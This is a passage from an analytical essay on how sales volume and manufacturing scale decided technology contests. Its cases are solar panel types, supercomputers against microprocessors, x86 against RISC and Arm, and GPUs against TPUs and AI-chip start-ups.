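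Most of the 80 percent comes from assuming that silicon improved slowly. Silicon prices actually fell by about 37 percent with each doubling between 2008 and 2018, partly because they had been so high during the shortage. When Hart tried a learning rate of 40 percent for silicon, thin film's advantage in 2016 shrank to about 15 percent. An advantage of that size might have supported a larger thin-film industry, but buyers would still have had to pay for the extra area. Hart concedes that cadmium is toxic, that tellurium is scarce, and that the process may be too difficult for most companies.

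He also cites a fall in invention. The number of solar inventions with patent applications in the United States, Europe and Japan together peaked in 2010, then dropped below where it had been before the Chinese surge. Patents by German and Japanese inventors fell by more than 90 percent in less than five years. The leading Chinese companies spent 1 to 2 percent of their revenue on research, compared with about 5 percent at First Solar.

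The collapse in polysilicon prices would have ended much of the thin-film boom anyway, so China's surge was not the only cause of the fall in patents. Silicon panels also kept improving. The average efficiency of newly installed panels rose from about 14 percent in 2008 to 18 percent in 2020, and the capital needed per unit of production fell by 85 percent between 2007 and 2018. Hart's case is stronger for thin film, because most of the companies that might have developed it disappeared.

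### New silicon cells

Since Hart's report, manufacturers have replaced PERC, then the main type of silicon cell, with TOPCon. PERC cells have an extra layer on the back of the wafer that reduces the loss of electrons there. TOPCon cells also have an extremely thin layer of oxide under their rear metal contacts, which lets current through but prevents more of those losses. TOPCon panels are about 23.5 percent efficient, compared with 21.7 percent for PERC.

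TOPCon overtook PERC in 2024, and by 2025 PERC had about 14 percent of the market, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV)* (2026), an industry survey by the German engineering association VDMA. The two now sell for almost the same price. Thin film had about 2 percent of the market in 2025, after more than thirty years of development.

TOPCon spread so much faster because it kept most of what silicon manufacturers already had. It uses silicon wafers and similar machines, and a company can convert a PERC line by adding some new equipment and steps, so TOPCon makers began with most of PERC's production experience. The finished panel also fits the same racks. Companies built new TOPCon factories too, and PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports that new capacity is overwhelmingly for TOPCon and other cells that use the same kind of wafer.

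Building so many factories has again left the industry with too much capacity. VDMA estimates that manufacturers could make 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year at the end of 2025, about twice the 706 gigawatts they shipped. The price of 9 cents a watt may therefore understate what silicon panels cost to produce. Even so, their price has fallen by about 26 percent with each doubling of total shipments since 1976.

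### Perovskite tandems

The next competitor to ordinary silicon cells is the tandem cell, which adds a thin film of perovskite, a type of crystal, on top of the silicon. The perovskite absorbs mainly blue and green light, and the silicon absorbs the red and infrared light that passes through. A tandem cell therefore wastes less energy as heat than silicon alone would. VDMA puts the practical efficiency limit for ordinary silicon cells at about 27 percent and expects mass-produced tandem cells to reach 32.3 percent in 2036.

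Durability is the main obstacle. Perovskites have broken down too quickly outdoors, and no tandem panel has yet been in use for the twenty years that banks would like to see. Norman (2026) reports in *Qcells secures ‘first’ UL, IEC certifications for perovskite tandem tech* that in July 2026 the manufacturer Qcells obtained the first certifications for a tandem panel under American and international standards. But the company would not release data on how fast its panels degrade in the field, according to The Vanguard USA's *Qcells plans gigawatt tandem solar factory for 2029*.

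Production of perovskite panels is still small. The Chinese company GCL says it opened a one-gigawatt factory in 2025, equal to less than 0.1 percent of the world's capacity for silicon cells. Qcells plans a factory of the same size for 2029. pv magazine's *Heliene announces commercial production of perovskite tandem modules using Caelux glass* (2026) reports that Heliene has started what it calls commercial-scale production in the United States of panels with an efficiency of at least 27 percent. Heliene makes them by placing perovskite-coated glass from another company, Caelux, over an ordinary silicon panel.

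VDMA's forecasts for tandems are not entirely consistent. In one part of its survey, it expects mass production to start around 2027, while in another it expects tandems to enter the market after 2028 and reach more than 17 percent of it by 2036. VDMA also warns that earlier forecasts for the start of mass production have proved unreliable.

Like TOPCon, a tandem can draw on silicon's production experience, and Qcells designed its new factory in Georgia so that it could switch to tandems later. But silicon panels are so cheap that the added perovskite layer must be cheap too. At 9 cents a watt, a square metre of silicon panel that is 24 percent efficient costs about $21.60. Raising its efficiency to 27 percent adds 30 watts, worth $2.70 at the same price. If land, racks and labour cost another $50 per square metre, the higher efficiency spreads that expense over more watts, and a buyer could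 pay about $9 extra for the perovskite layer, provided the panel lasted as long as an ordinary one.

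## Mass-market microprocessors against faster specialised computers

Chipmakers start with silicon wafers, as solar manufacturers do, but spend far more before they sell anything, which gives a great advantage to whoever sells the most chips. In the late 1980s, the fastest computers used processors that companies such as Cray Research designed for scientific work and sold only by the dozen. Within about ten years, machines built from microprocessors, which each fit a whole processor on one chip, had taken most of that market. Intel's microprocessors also outlasted simpler designs that were at first faster, but Intel later lost its own lead to chips made for phones.

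### Why volume matters so much in chips

A chipmaker uses light to print circuits onto a wafer, layer by layer, through patterned plates called masks. One wafer holds dozens or hundreds of chips, and the factory processes them all together, so each additional chip costs little to make. But the design, the masks and the factory cost the same no matter how many chips the company sells.

The computer scientist Bill Dally (2005) argued that governments could afford to develop processors specially for supercomputers. He estimated that the first chip would cost $10 million and each further one $200. The $10 million adds $100 to the cost of each chip if 100,000 are made, for a total of $300, but only ten cents if 100 million are made. The table shows the same calculation for more expensive designs.

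| Cost of the design | Added to each of 100,000 chips | Added to each of 100 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100 | $0.10 |
| $100 million | $1,000 | $1 |
| $1 billion | $10,000 | $10 |

High sales volume therefore pays for a better chip as well as making each one cheaper. A company that sells 100 million chips can spend a hundred times as much on design as Dally's custom chipmaker and still add only $10 to the cost of each.

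Factories have the same effect. Suppose a factory costs $2 billion, lasts five years and can process 20,000 wafers a month, with 100 working chips on each. The building and machines add about $17 to the cost of each chip at full capacity, and $167 at a tenth of capacity. An order for 100,000 chips would keep the factory busy for a day and a half, so a company that sells so few cannot sensibly own a factory just for them. It has to use one that also makes other products or supplies other companies.

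### Vector supercomputers

An ordinary processor adds two lists of 64 numbers by running an add instruction 64 times, along with other instructions that keep count, while a vector processor does it with one instruction. The numbers stream through the vector processor's arithmetic circuits one after another, so its memory must deliver them fast enough to keep up.

Seymour Cray's company, Cray Research, delivered its first vector computer, the Cray-1, to Los Alamos in 1976. *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999) puts the Cray-1's advantage over conventional machines at more than tenfold. The company had sold 65 by 1984. There were 187 vector supercomputers in the world in 1986 and 530 in 1992, about 60 percent of them from Cray Research. PC makers sold more than 30 million machines in 1992 alone.

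### The "killer micros"

Eugene Brooks of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicted in 1989 that microprocessors would take over supercomputing. He argued this in McCalpin's *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (1989) and Stein's *Evans and Sutherland quits the superbusiness* (1989), two discussions on Usenet, an early network of online forums. He wrote that the best microprocessors already beat supercomputers on programs that handle numbers one at a time, and would beat them on vector programs within a few years. He expected that future supercomputers would contain hundreds or thousands of ordinary microprocessors, and that only the network connecting them would need a special design.

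Brooks based his argument on development costs. Microprocessors were expensive to develop, but their makers spread the cost over a large market. The next Cray machine, the Cray-3, was costing more than $100 million to develop, and he thought Cray might sell a few tens of machines. At 30 machines, development alone would add $3.3 million to the cost of each. By contrast, the first sale of a Cray-1 had more than paid for that machine's development.

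John McCalpin, an oceanographer, replied that some of his programs ran over 100 times as fast on a vector supercomputer as on a new workstation, a powerful desktop computer for engineers and scientists. He also doubted that mass-market chips would ever get memory as fast as a vector processor's. Each arithmetic unit in a vector processor needed to move 24 bytes of data every clock cycle, enough to read two numbers and write one. Ordinary programs could not use memory that fast, which gave chipmakers a financial reason to leave it out. And hardly anyone knew how to write programs for a thousand processors.

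Another participant, George Seibel, pointed out that most scientists shared a supercomputer with many others. Few of them could pay whatever it took to get the fastest possible answer. They wanted the most computing for their money, which microprocessors provided.

### Cray's gallium arsenide computer

Seymour Cray tried to stay ahead by using chips made from a new material, gallium arsenide. Electrons move faster in it than in silicon, so its circuits can switch faster. In 1989 he left Cray Research to found Cray Computer, which built the Cray-3 with these chips.

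The Cray-3 cost $30 million and ran at 474 megahertz, about 1.6 times the speed of the fastest silicon microprocessor of 1995, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section*. It was hard to manufacture, and Cray had to invest in the company that made its chips. His company lent one machine to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. NCAR's *Cray Computer Corporation* records that the machine drew 90,000 watts and that NCAR shut it down in March 1995, when the company filed for bankruptcy.

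In the 1989 discussion that McCalpin joined, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that silicon would beat gallium arsenide because silicon chipmakers had a huge market to pay for improvements. That market probably explains why Cray's lead in clock speed was so small. But the Los Angeles Times (1995) also blamed Cray's failure on technical and financial trouble from the start and a fall in government funding after the Cold War. A company that depended on a few government laboratories might have failed then even without competition from microprocessors.

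### How microprocessors took over

Researchers have published the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest computers, twice a year since June 1993. They rank the machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. The figures in the table come from Strohmaier and colleagues' 1999 study and its sequel, *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005).

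| List | Position |
|---|---|
| June 1993 | Vector machines hold five of the top ten places; 156 of the 500 systems are massively parallel |
| June 1996 | A conventional vector machine makes the top ten for the last time |
| November 1998 | Microprocessor-based machines hold all of the top ten places |
| November 1999 | The list includes 7 clusters |
| November 2000 | 6 systems use Intel processors |
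| November 2004 | The list includes 294 clusters, and 318 systems use Intel processors |

The change came in two stages. First, makers of massively parallel computers connected hundreds or thousands of processors, mostly standard microprocessors by the mid-1990s, through networks of their own design. Buyers then replaced the special networks and cabinets too, using clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers connected by a network that anyone can buy. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate that clusters gave roughly ten times as much computing per dollar on suitable programs.

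Using cheap processors did not save the companies that led the first stage. Thinking Machines, whose computers took the top four places in June 1993, stopped making hardware the next year. It had designed its computers to be built at the largest sizes, so buyers of small ones paid for connections they didn't need. Of 14 major supercomputer makers in the early 1990s, only four were still independent at the end of the decade. Workstation companies such as Sun and Silicon Graphics, which could also sell their machines to businesses, took over much of the market.

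Strohmaier and colleagues credit the success of microprocessors to both large-scale production and RISC, a new kind of processor design that had made them much faster. With large-scale production alone, microprocessors would have been cheap but too slow for supercomputers.

### What the clusters did worse

McCalpin was right about memory. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) compared how many numbers a processor could fetch from memory for each arithmetic operation it could perform. The figure was 0.11 for an Intel Xeon, 0.33 for a Cray X1 vector processor and 0.5 for the Japanese NEC SX-6.

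The gap was wider for programs that jump around in memory. A mass-market processor fetches data in blocks, often of 16 numbers, because most programs soon need the neighbouring ones. A program that needs only one number from each block wastes fifteen-sixteenths of the memory bandwidth. The Xeon then gets one useful number for roughly every 140 operations it could have performed. Simulations with irregular grids, for example, may run at a small fraction of a cluster's advertised speed.

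The Council also described how low volume held back the specialised chips. Their makers could not afford the painstaking circuit design that went into mass-market processors, so the chips ran at only about a quarter of the speed of those processors on work that could not use vectors. Memory makers could have built much faster memory for them, but without a large market it would have been prohibitively expensive.

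In 2002 NEC's Earth Simulator, a vector machine for climate research, became the fastest computer in the world and was unusually efficient on many real programs. It cost about $500 million, including its building. The National Research Council concluded that clusters met the needs of many users, that some important applications still needed custom machines, and that the market for those machines was too small to support their makers. If the government wanted such machines, it would have to keep paying for their development.

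The TOP500 probably overstates the success of clusters. It ranks machines by Linpack, a benchmark that reuses its data so much that slow memory hardly matters. The lower part of the list also includes many ordinary business computers. HPCwire's *The New Face of the TOP500* (2007) treats only the top 100 as true supercomputers, and clusters made up just 51 percent of those.

Even so, this contest meets the tests for a victory by scale better than the steam hammer or the Sherman tank. Specialised computers were available and were better at something buyers wanted, but many buyers gave them up for something cheaper. Most of the sales volume for microprocessors also came from other markets. Supercomputer buyers were too few to make any chip cheap, but they could use one that sales to other buyers had already made cheap.

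### IBM's slower and cheaper chips

Mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines use, went through a similar change in their circuits. The fastest ones used bipolar transistors, usually in a type of circuit called ECL. These circuits switch very quickly but draw current constantly, so engineers can't pack many together without elaborate cooling. CMOS, the type of circuit in microprocessors, draws most of its power only when it switches. It was slower but improved rapidly as chipmakers shrank transistors.

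In the 1989 discussion that Stein started, an engineer at the computer maker Multiflow mocked people who had predicted ten years earlier that CMOS would replace ECL. Almost every high-end processor then on sale still used ECL. A few years later, the whole industry was switching to CMOS.

IBM sold its first CMOS mainframes in 1994. Each of their processors was much slower than a bipolar one, so IBM put several in a machine and asked customers to divide their work among them. Hitachi won some customers who needed a faster single processor by selling a mainframe that still contained bipolar circuits. IBM's CMOS machines did not clearly overtake its old bipolar ones until about 1998.

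Mainframes never became a mass-market product, and IBM went on designing special processors for them. But it manufactured those processors with CMOS technology, which was also used for mass-market chips. Every company that made CMOS memory chips or microprocessors helped to pay for better equipment, which IBM could use for a few thousand mainframes.

### What RISC improved

Each family of processors has an instruction set, the list of basic commands that its programs can use. A program compiled for one instruction set does not run on another unless something translates it. IBM chose an Intel processor for its 1981 PC, and the instruction set of that processor and its successors became known as x86.

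Intel introduced x86 in 1978, when memory was scarce and slow. Programs took up less memory if each instruction did several things, such as fetching a number, adding to it and putting it back. In 1980 David Patterson and a team at Berkeley started work on the opposite approach, the reduced instruction set computer, or RISC. Its instructions are simple and usually all the same length, and they work on numbers held in fast storage inside the processor. That makes it easier to start a new instruction before the previous one has finished.

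The time T that a program takes is

$$T = N \times C \times t$$

where N is the number of instructions, C is the average number of clock cycles that each takes and t is the length of a cycle. RISC increases N but reduces C by more. If a program needs a million complex instructions at six cycles each, it takes six million cycles. If it needs two million simple instructions at one and a half cycles each, it takes three million and finishes in half the time.

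In 1991 Dileep Bhandarkar and Douglas Clark compared two computers with a similar internal organisation, one with a RISC processor and one from Digital's older VAX family. On nine test programs, the VAX needed on average 2.7 times as many cycles as the RISC machine. The figure shows the advantage of RISC over complex instructions, but not specifically over Intel's processors, because the VAX was not an x86 machine.

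### How Intel caught up

By the mid-1980s most of Intel wanted to move to RISC, according to Stratechery's *Intel's Death and Potential Revival*. Pat Gelsinger, who led the design of the 486 processor, argued against it. He thought RISC was at most twice as fast. Intel's chips doubled in speed about every two years, while writing new software for a different instruction set would take five years or more. By then, x86 would have passed the speed that had made RISC attractive.

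The weakness of this argument is that RISC chips were getting faster too. If both designs double in speed every two years, the one that starts ahead stays ahead. To close the gap, Intel had to improve faster than its rivals, and PC sales gave it the money to do so.

Intel's Pentium Pro of 1995 translated x86 instructions into simpler steps, called micro-ops, as a program ran. An instruction to add to a number in memory, for example, became separate steps to load the number, add to it and store the result. The processor could then reorder and overlap these steps as a RISC chip would, and old software ran without changes.

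Translation takes up space on the chip, but this mattered less as chips gained transistors. If translation needed a million transistors, it would use 18 percent of the 5.5 million in the Pentium Pro, but only about 2 percent of the 42 million in the Pentium 4 of 2000.

At its launch, the fastest Pentium Pro scored about 8 on SPECint95, a standard test of general-purpose speed. Digital's 300-megahertz Alpha, among the fastest RISC chips, scored a little over 7. Digital soon regained the lead with a faster version, and the Alpha was still nearly twice as fast on scientific calculations. But most buyers would have had to change their software to switch to the Alpha, and Intel had almost eliminated the speed they would have gained in general-purpose work by doing so.

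Customers bought about 60 million PCs in 1995, most of them with x86 processors, and well under a million RISC workstations. If Intel and a RISC company had each spent $300 million developing a processor, the development cost would have been $6 a chip over 50 million chips and $600 a chip over half a million. Intel spent about $3.6 billion of its roughly $16 billion in revenue that year on factories and equipment, more than any workstation maker could spend on chips.

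### Software compatibility or scale?

Intel had an advantage in software compatibility as well as scale. Most PC buyers never considered a RISC computer, because it would not run their programs. Stratechery treats this software lock-in as the source of the profits that paid for Intel's factories. If that is right, compatibility created Intel's sales volume.

Intel's attempt to replace x86 supports this view. Intel and Hewlett-Packard developed Itanium, a processor with a new instruction set, which went on sale in 2001. It had Intel's money and factories behind it, but it ran x86 programs slowly and sold poorly. It was also late and hard to program, so poor compatibility wasn't the only reason it failed. In 2003 Intel's smaller rival AMD extended x86 to handle more memory while still running old software, and Intel had to do the same. AMD never approached Intel's volume, yet it outlasted most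 of the larger companies that made RISC computers.

Although Itanium failed, it helped to finish off RISC. Hewlett-Packard, Silicon Graphics and Compaq, which had bought Digital, gave up their own designs and planned to use Itanium instead, partly because processors had become expensive to develop and partly because they had high expectations of Itanium.

Other buyers chose x86 when compatibility was no help or even a drawback. Apple's computers had used RISC processors since 1994, and its customers' programs did not run on x86. But Apple began moving to Intel in 2006 because its existing suppliers could not offer low-power chips that were fast enough. Scientists could usually recompile their own programs, so they had little need for PC software, yet the number of TOP500 systems with Intel processors rose from 6 to 318 in four years. In the PC market itself, x86 probably won because of compatibility,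 which gave Intel the volume to make chips that were good and cheap enough to win other markets.

### Phones carry Arm and TSMC past Intel

The first iPhone, released in 2007, had a processor based on a RISC design from Arm, a British company that licenses designs to other chipmakers. Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, later said he had turned down the iPhone business because Apple's price was below Intel's forecast cost. He added that the cost forecast had been wrong and that the volume was 100 times what anyone had expected. Tony Fadell, who led the iPhone's hardware development, told Stratechery that the real obstacle was power consumption. He said Intel kept adapting desktop chips, while a phone needed a chip designed from the start to save battery.

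Compatibility did not help Intel in smartphones. Programmers had to write new software for a small touchscreen anyway, so they lost little by writing it for Arm. By 2016 phone makers were shipping about 1.5 billion smartphones a year, more than five times the number of PCs, and nearly all of these phones had Arm processors.

Most of the companies that designed these chips had no factories. Many used Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips only for other companies. TSMC could fill one factory with orders from dozens of customers, so a designer no longer needed sales as large as Intel's to use an advanced factory. Apple also agreed to buy the first year's output of each new manufacturing process, which gave TSMC the confidence to invest.

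In 2018 TSMC began mass-producing chips with a process roughly equivalent to one that Intel had planned for about 2016 but did not use in volume until 2019. AMD moved its main processors to TSMC and took customers from Intel. In 2020 Apple began replacing the Intel chips in its computers with its own Arm-based chips.

The volume of phone chips does not fully explain why TSMC overtook Intel, however. In 2018 Intel had about twice TSMC's revenue and spent roughly $15 billion on factories and equipment, compared with TSMC's $10 billion, so it could still afford to compete. Intel fell behind largely because it had tried to shrink its circuits too far in one step, and too many of the resulting chips were defective. Making phone chips had given TSMC enough money and experience to take advantage of that mistake.

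Intel's lead in volume was secure only while the largest market used the kind of chip it made. The RISC companies had competed with Intel for customers who already owned x86 software, and most of those companies lost. Arm's customers sold to people buying their first smartphone, and built a larger volume than Intel's before they challenged it in PCs and servers. Intel could have made Arm chips in its own factories, as Stratechery urged in 2013, but that business was less profitable than selling server processors.

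### The position in 2026

TSMC's costs are now about 30 percent below Intel's, according to an analysts' estimate in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia resets the economics of AI factories, again* (2026). In 2025, TSMC earned roughly 70 percent of the world's revenue from making chips for other companies. It also makes the graphics processors that most AI companies use.

Intel has been trying since 2021 to become a contract manufacturer too. It has to persuade companies whose processors compete with its own to trust it with their designs, and it has used TSMC to make some of its own products. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. SiliconANGLE's analysts think Intel's dominance is over but that it can remain a processor supplier, partly through a deal that lets its x86 chips work closely with Nvidia's graphics processors.

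The x86 instruction set has lasted better than Intel's lead in manufacturing. Most PCs and servers still used it in 2025, nearly half a century after its introduction, though many newer ones had AMD processors made by TSMC. Arm is gaining in data centres, where companies such as Amazon design their own processors and control enough of the software to move it to Arm.

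## Graphics processors against purpose-built AI chips

Like the supercomputer buyers of the 1990s, neural-network researchers got cheap processors because a larger market had paid to develop them. They used graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia and its rivals had designed for video games. GPUs now supply most of the world's AI computing power. Purpose-built chips are gaining on them, especially the ones Google designs for its own data centres. Meanwhile, Nvidia has redesigned the GPU so thoroughly for AI that the two kinds of chip are now much more alike.

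### Neural-network chips before 2000

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers, and inference is the use of the trained network. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding, which simple circuits can do, so engineers in the 1980s began to build chips specifically for neural networks.

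Intel's ETANN chip of 1989 held 10,240 weights and did its arithmetic with analogue circuits. A few years later, Bell Labs' ANNA chip could read about 1,000 handwritten characters a second. Neither led to a lasting line of products. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blames the high cost of revising custom chips and the lack of a consumer market to pay for it. She also argues that many special AI machines of the period suited logic programming, then the main approach to AI, better than neural networks. But engineers at Berkeley built one of her examples, the Ring Array Processor, specifically to train neural networks.

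Ordinary processors also improved too fast for special chips to stay ahead for long. Suppose ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, and a special chip took three years to develop and was ten times as fast as the ordinary processors available when design work began. Ordinary processors would have caught up less than four years after the chip went on sale.

### GPUs, CUDA and AlexNet

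A game running at 60 frames a second on a high-definition screen needs about 124 million pixels a second. The computer can calculate each pixel's colour without waiting for the others, so a graphics processor (GPU) has many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) has only a few units and uses much of its area to run one sequence of instructions quickly.

Neural networks suit GPUs because each layer's work is a matrix multiplication, and a GPU can calculate all the numbers in the result at once. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations but involves only three million different numbers, so the chip can also reuse each number hundreds of times after fetching it. Memory speed therefore matters less than in most scientific programs.

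At first researchers had to write their calculations as graphics operations, for example by storing numbers as the colours of an image. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let researchers program its GPUs in a version of the C language. CUDA ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a student with a gaming PC could try it. Nvidia spent about $1 billion on research and development in the year to January 2012, and most of its revenue came from graphics.

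That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million pictures for five or six days, using two gaming graphics cards that sold new for about $500 each. The right answer was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

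In the same year, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team trained a network of similar size on three machines with four GPUs each, though Hooker gives the total as four GPUs. After results like these, most researchers in the field switched to GPUs and wrote their software for CUDA.

GPUs beat CPUs through better design, even though CPUs had the larger market. GPUs were much better at this kind of arithmetic, and sales to gamers had already made them cheap, an advantage the makers of ETANN and ANNA had lacked.

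### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but few others took neural networks seriously until GPUs arrived, because CPUs were slow at multiplying matrices.

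A general lack of computing power probably explains at least as much of the delay. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of about 1990, would have needed nearly six years for this, even at its theoretical peak speed. No suitable collection of labelled photographs existed until 2009 either. Better-suited chips might have brought the breakthrough forward by several years, but probably not by twenty.

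The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is a harder case. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and must finish each step before starting the next. In training, a transformer processes all the words at once and compares each with the others. This takes more arithmetic, since 1,000 words make about a million pairs and 2,000 words make about four million. But a GPU can do many calculations at once, so the extra arithmetic takes less time than waiting for each step would.

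The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 gave parallel training as one of its main advantages, so its fit with parallel hardware was not luck. The transformer also had a strength that hardware can't explain. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI compared transformers with recurrent networks that had the same number of weights, and found that the transformers made better use of long passages when predicting the next word, a result that does not depend on how fast either network runs.

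Capsule networks, an attempt to make image recognition less sensitive to the angle of an object, fit GPUs badly. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, which reported that these networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's chips. This made them expensive to test at a large size, so nobody knows how good they could have become, or whether they were better than other networks.

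Chipmakers can also adapt to a new idea once enough buyers want it. Researchers had found that they could delete many of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but GPUs gained almost nothing from the scattered gaps this left. In 2020 Nvidia released a GPU that could skip deleted weights if they followed a regular pattern, two in every group of four. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, calls the hardware lottery double-edged because it concentrates effort on methods that already work but may hold back others, such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. A new chip takes two or three years to develop, while AI methods can change within months, so designers prefer to build for methods that already have customers.

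### Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

In 2013 Google estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as much computing capacity. In response, it designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in 2015. The first TPU had a grid of 65,536 multipliers. The weights stayed in the grid while the inputs flowed through it, and each multiplier passed its result straight to a neighbour, so the chip rarely had to fetch anything from memory.

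Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google, says the TPU performs 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks. But Google was comparing it with an Intel server processor and an older type of Nvidia GPU that had no special circuits for multiplying matrices. The first TPU could only do inference, and Google added training in the second version.

Google still designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the detailed design and orders the chips from TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. It finds that Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter.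 Google has also started to deliver TPU systems to customers' own data centres, but the revenue was still small in mid-2026, according to the investor Tunguz.

Amazon's main AI chip is Trainium. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, claimed in July 2026 that the company's whole chip operation would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate business, according to Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. That figure also covers Amazon's ordinary server processors. Trainium's own volume is hard to establish, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its Trainium estimates as its least certain.

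### Start-ups

Start-ups have mostly tried to beat GPUs at inference, where speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can read memory. To produce each new word, the chip has to read nearly all of the language model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Two of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which can each read 3.35 terabytes a second, need about 21 milliseconds to read them all, so a single user gets at most 48 words a second. Operators make up for this by serving many users at once on the same GPUs, which lowers the cost of each word but doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

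Cerebras cuts the delay by making one chip from an entire silicon wafer, which leaves room for far more fast memory next to the arithmetic units. A few defects would ruin an ordinary chip of that size, but Cerebras includes spare circuits and routes around the faulty ones. Gwern's *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* cites a company benchmark in which a 70-billion-weight model ran 20 times as fast on Cerebras hardware as on H100s. Cerebras has deals with OpenAI and Amazon, and in May 2026 it held the chip industry's largest initial public offering to date.

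Groq also relied on fast on-chip memory, but its ordinary-sized chips held only 230 megabytes each, so a 140-gigabyte model would need about 600 of them. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. Groq's investors did well, but its design became part of Nvidia's business instead of replacing it.

Graphcore, a British company with a similar idea, raised about $700 million. Its chips ran some unusual networks well, but the company never won many customers, and its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million. The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for less than Graphcore's investors had put in.

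Neuromorphic chips depart further from the GPU by imitating the brain. They send brief pulses between artificial neurons, and use little power because a neuron that receives no pulse does almost nothing. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, contains 1,152 of these chips with 1.15 billion neurons in total, but it is a research machine. Transformers gain little from this approach because they keep most of a chip's circuits busy, and networks designed for pulses are harder to train.

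Optical chips multiply with light, which can be fast and efficient. But they have to convert numbers into light and back, and they need electronic memory because light is hard to store. The conversions and the memory cancel much of the gain. Lightmatter, a start-up that began with optical computing, now concentrates on optical links between electronic chips. It can sell these links to companies that already use GPUs.

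### How much each company supplies

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and more than 66 percent of the computing power. The table shows each company's output in the last quarter of 2025, taken from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Output is given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

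| Designer | Computing power shipped (thousand H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976 | 22% |
| AMD | 226 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132 | 3% |

By November 2026, Nvidia was supplying about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they leave out smaller designers such as Microsoft and Meta.

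Other estimates of Nvidia's share range from a third to nine-tenths, largely because they measure different things. Mint gives roughly 90 percent of the accelerator market, while Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives about 70 percent. Figures based on sales probably favour Nvidia, because it sells a chip for several times what it costs to make, while Google gets its TPUs for much less. Counting chips instead gives Nvidia a smaller share. The research firm DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of units to fall to 33.1 percent in 2027, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. DIGITIMES forecasts that more than eight million of that year's 26 million accelerators will be TPUs.

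Peak speed can also understate how useful a chip is. Epoch AI has estimated how many long AI tasks the world's chips could handle at once, taking into account memory and links as well as arithmetic. Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation of GPUs, supplied 73 percent of this capacity in mid-2026 but only 50 percent of peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Google's newest TPU supplied about 14 percent. The estimate is theoretical, and in a test with one real model a Blackwell system achieved about half the predicted output.

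The trend is uncertain. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance spreading from training into inference, where start-ups had hoped to find an opening. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that rivals were winning over customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026.

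### Why large buyers do better than start-ups

Google and Amazon can use enough chips themselves to justify designing their own. Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a GPU, and a large buyer could have an equally good chip made for $15,000, including its partner's profit. If the design costs $500 million, the buyer recovers that after about 33,000 chips. Broadcom shipped 24 times that many TPUs in a single quarter.

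Nvidia's profit margin of about 75 percent gives its largest customers a reason to design competing chips, and makes this feasible even if their chips are not as good. Once a customer has recovered the design cost, two chips that are each half as good as an Nvidia GPU would cost no more than one GPU, leaving aside the extra power and servers.

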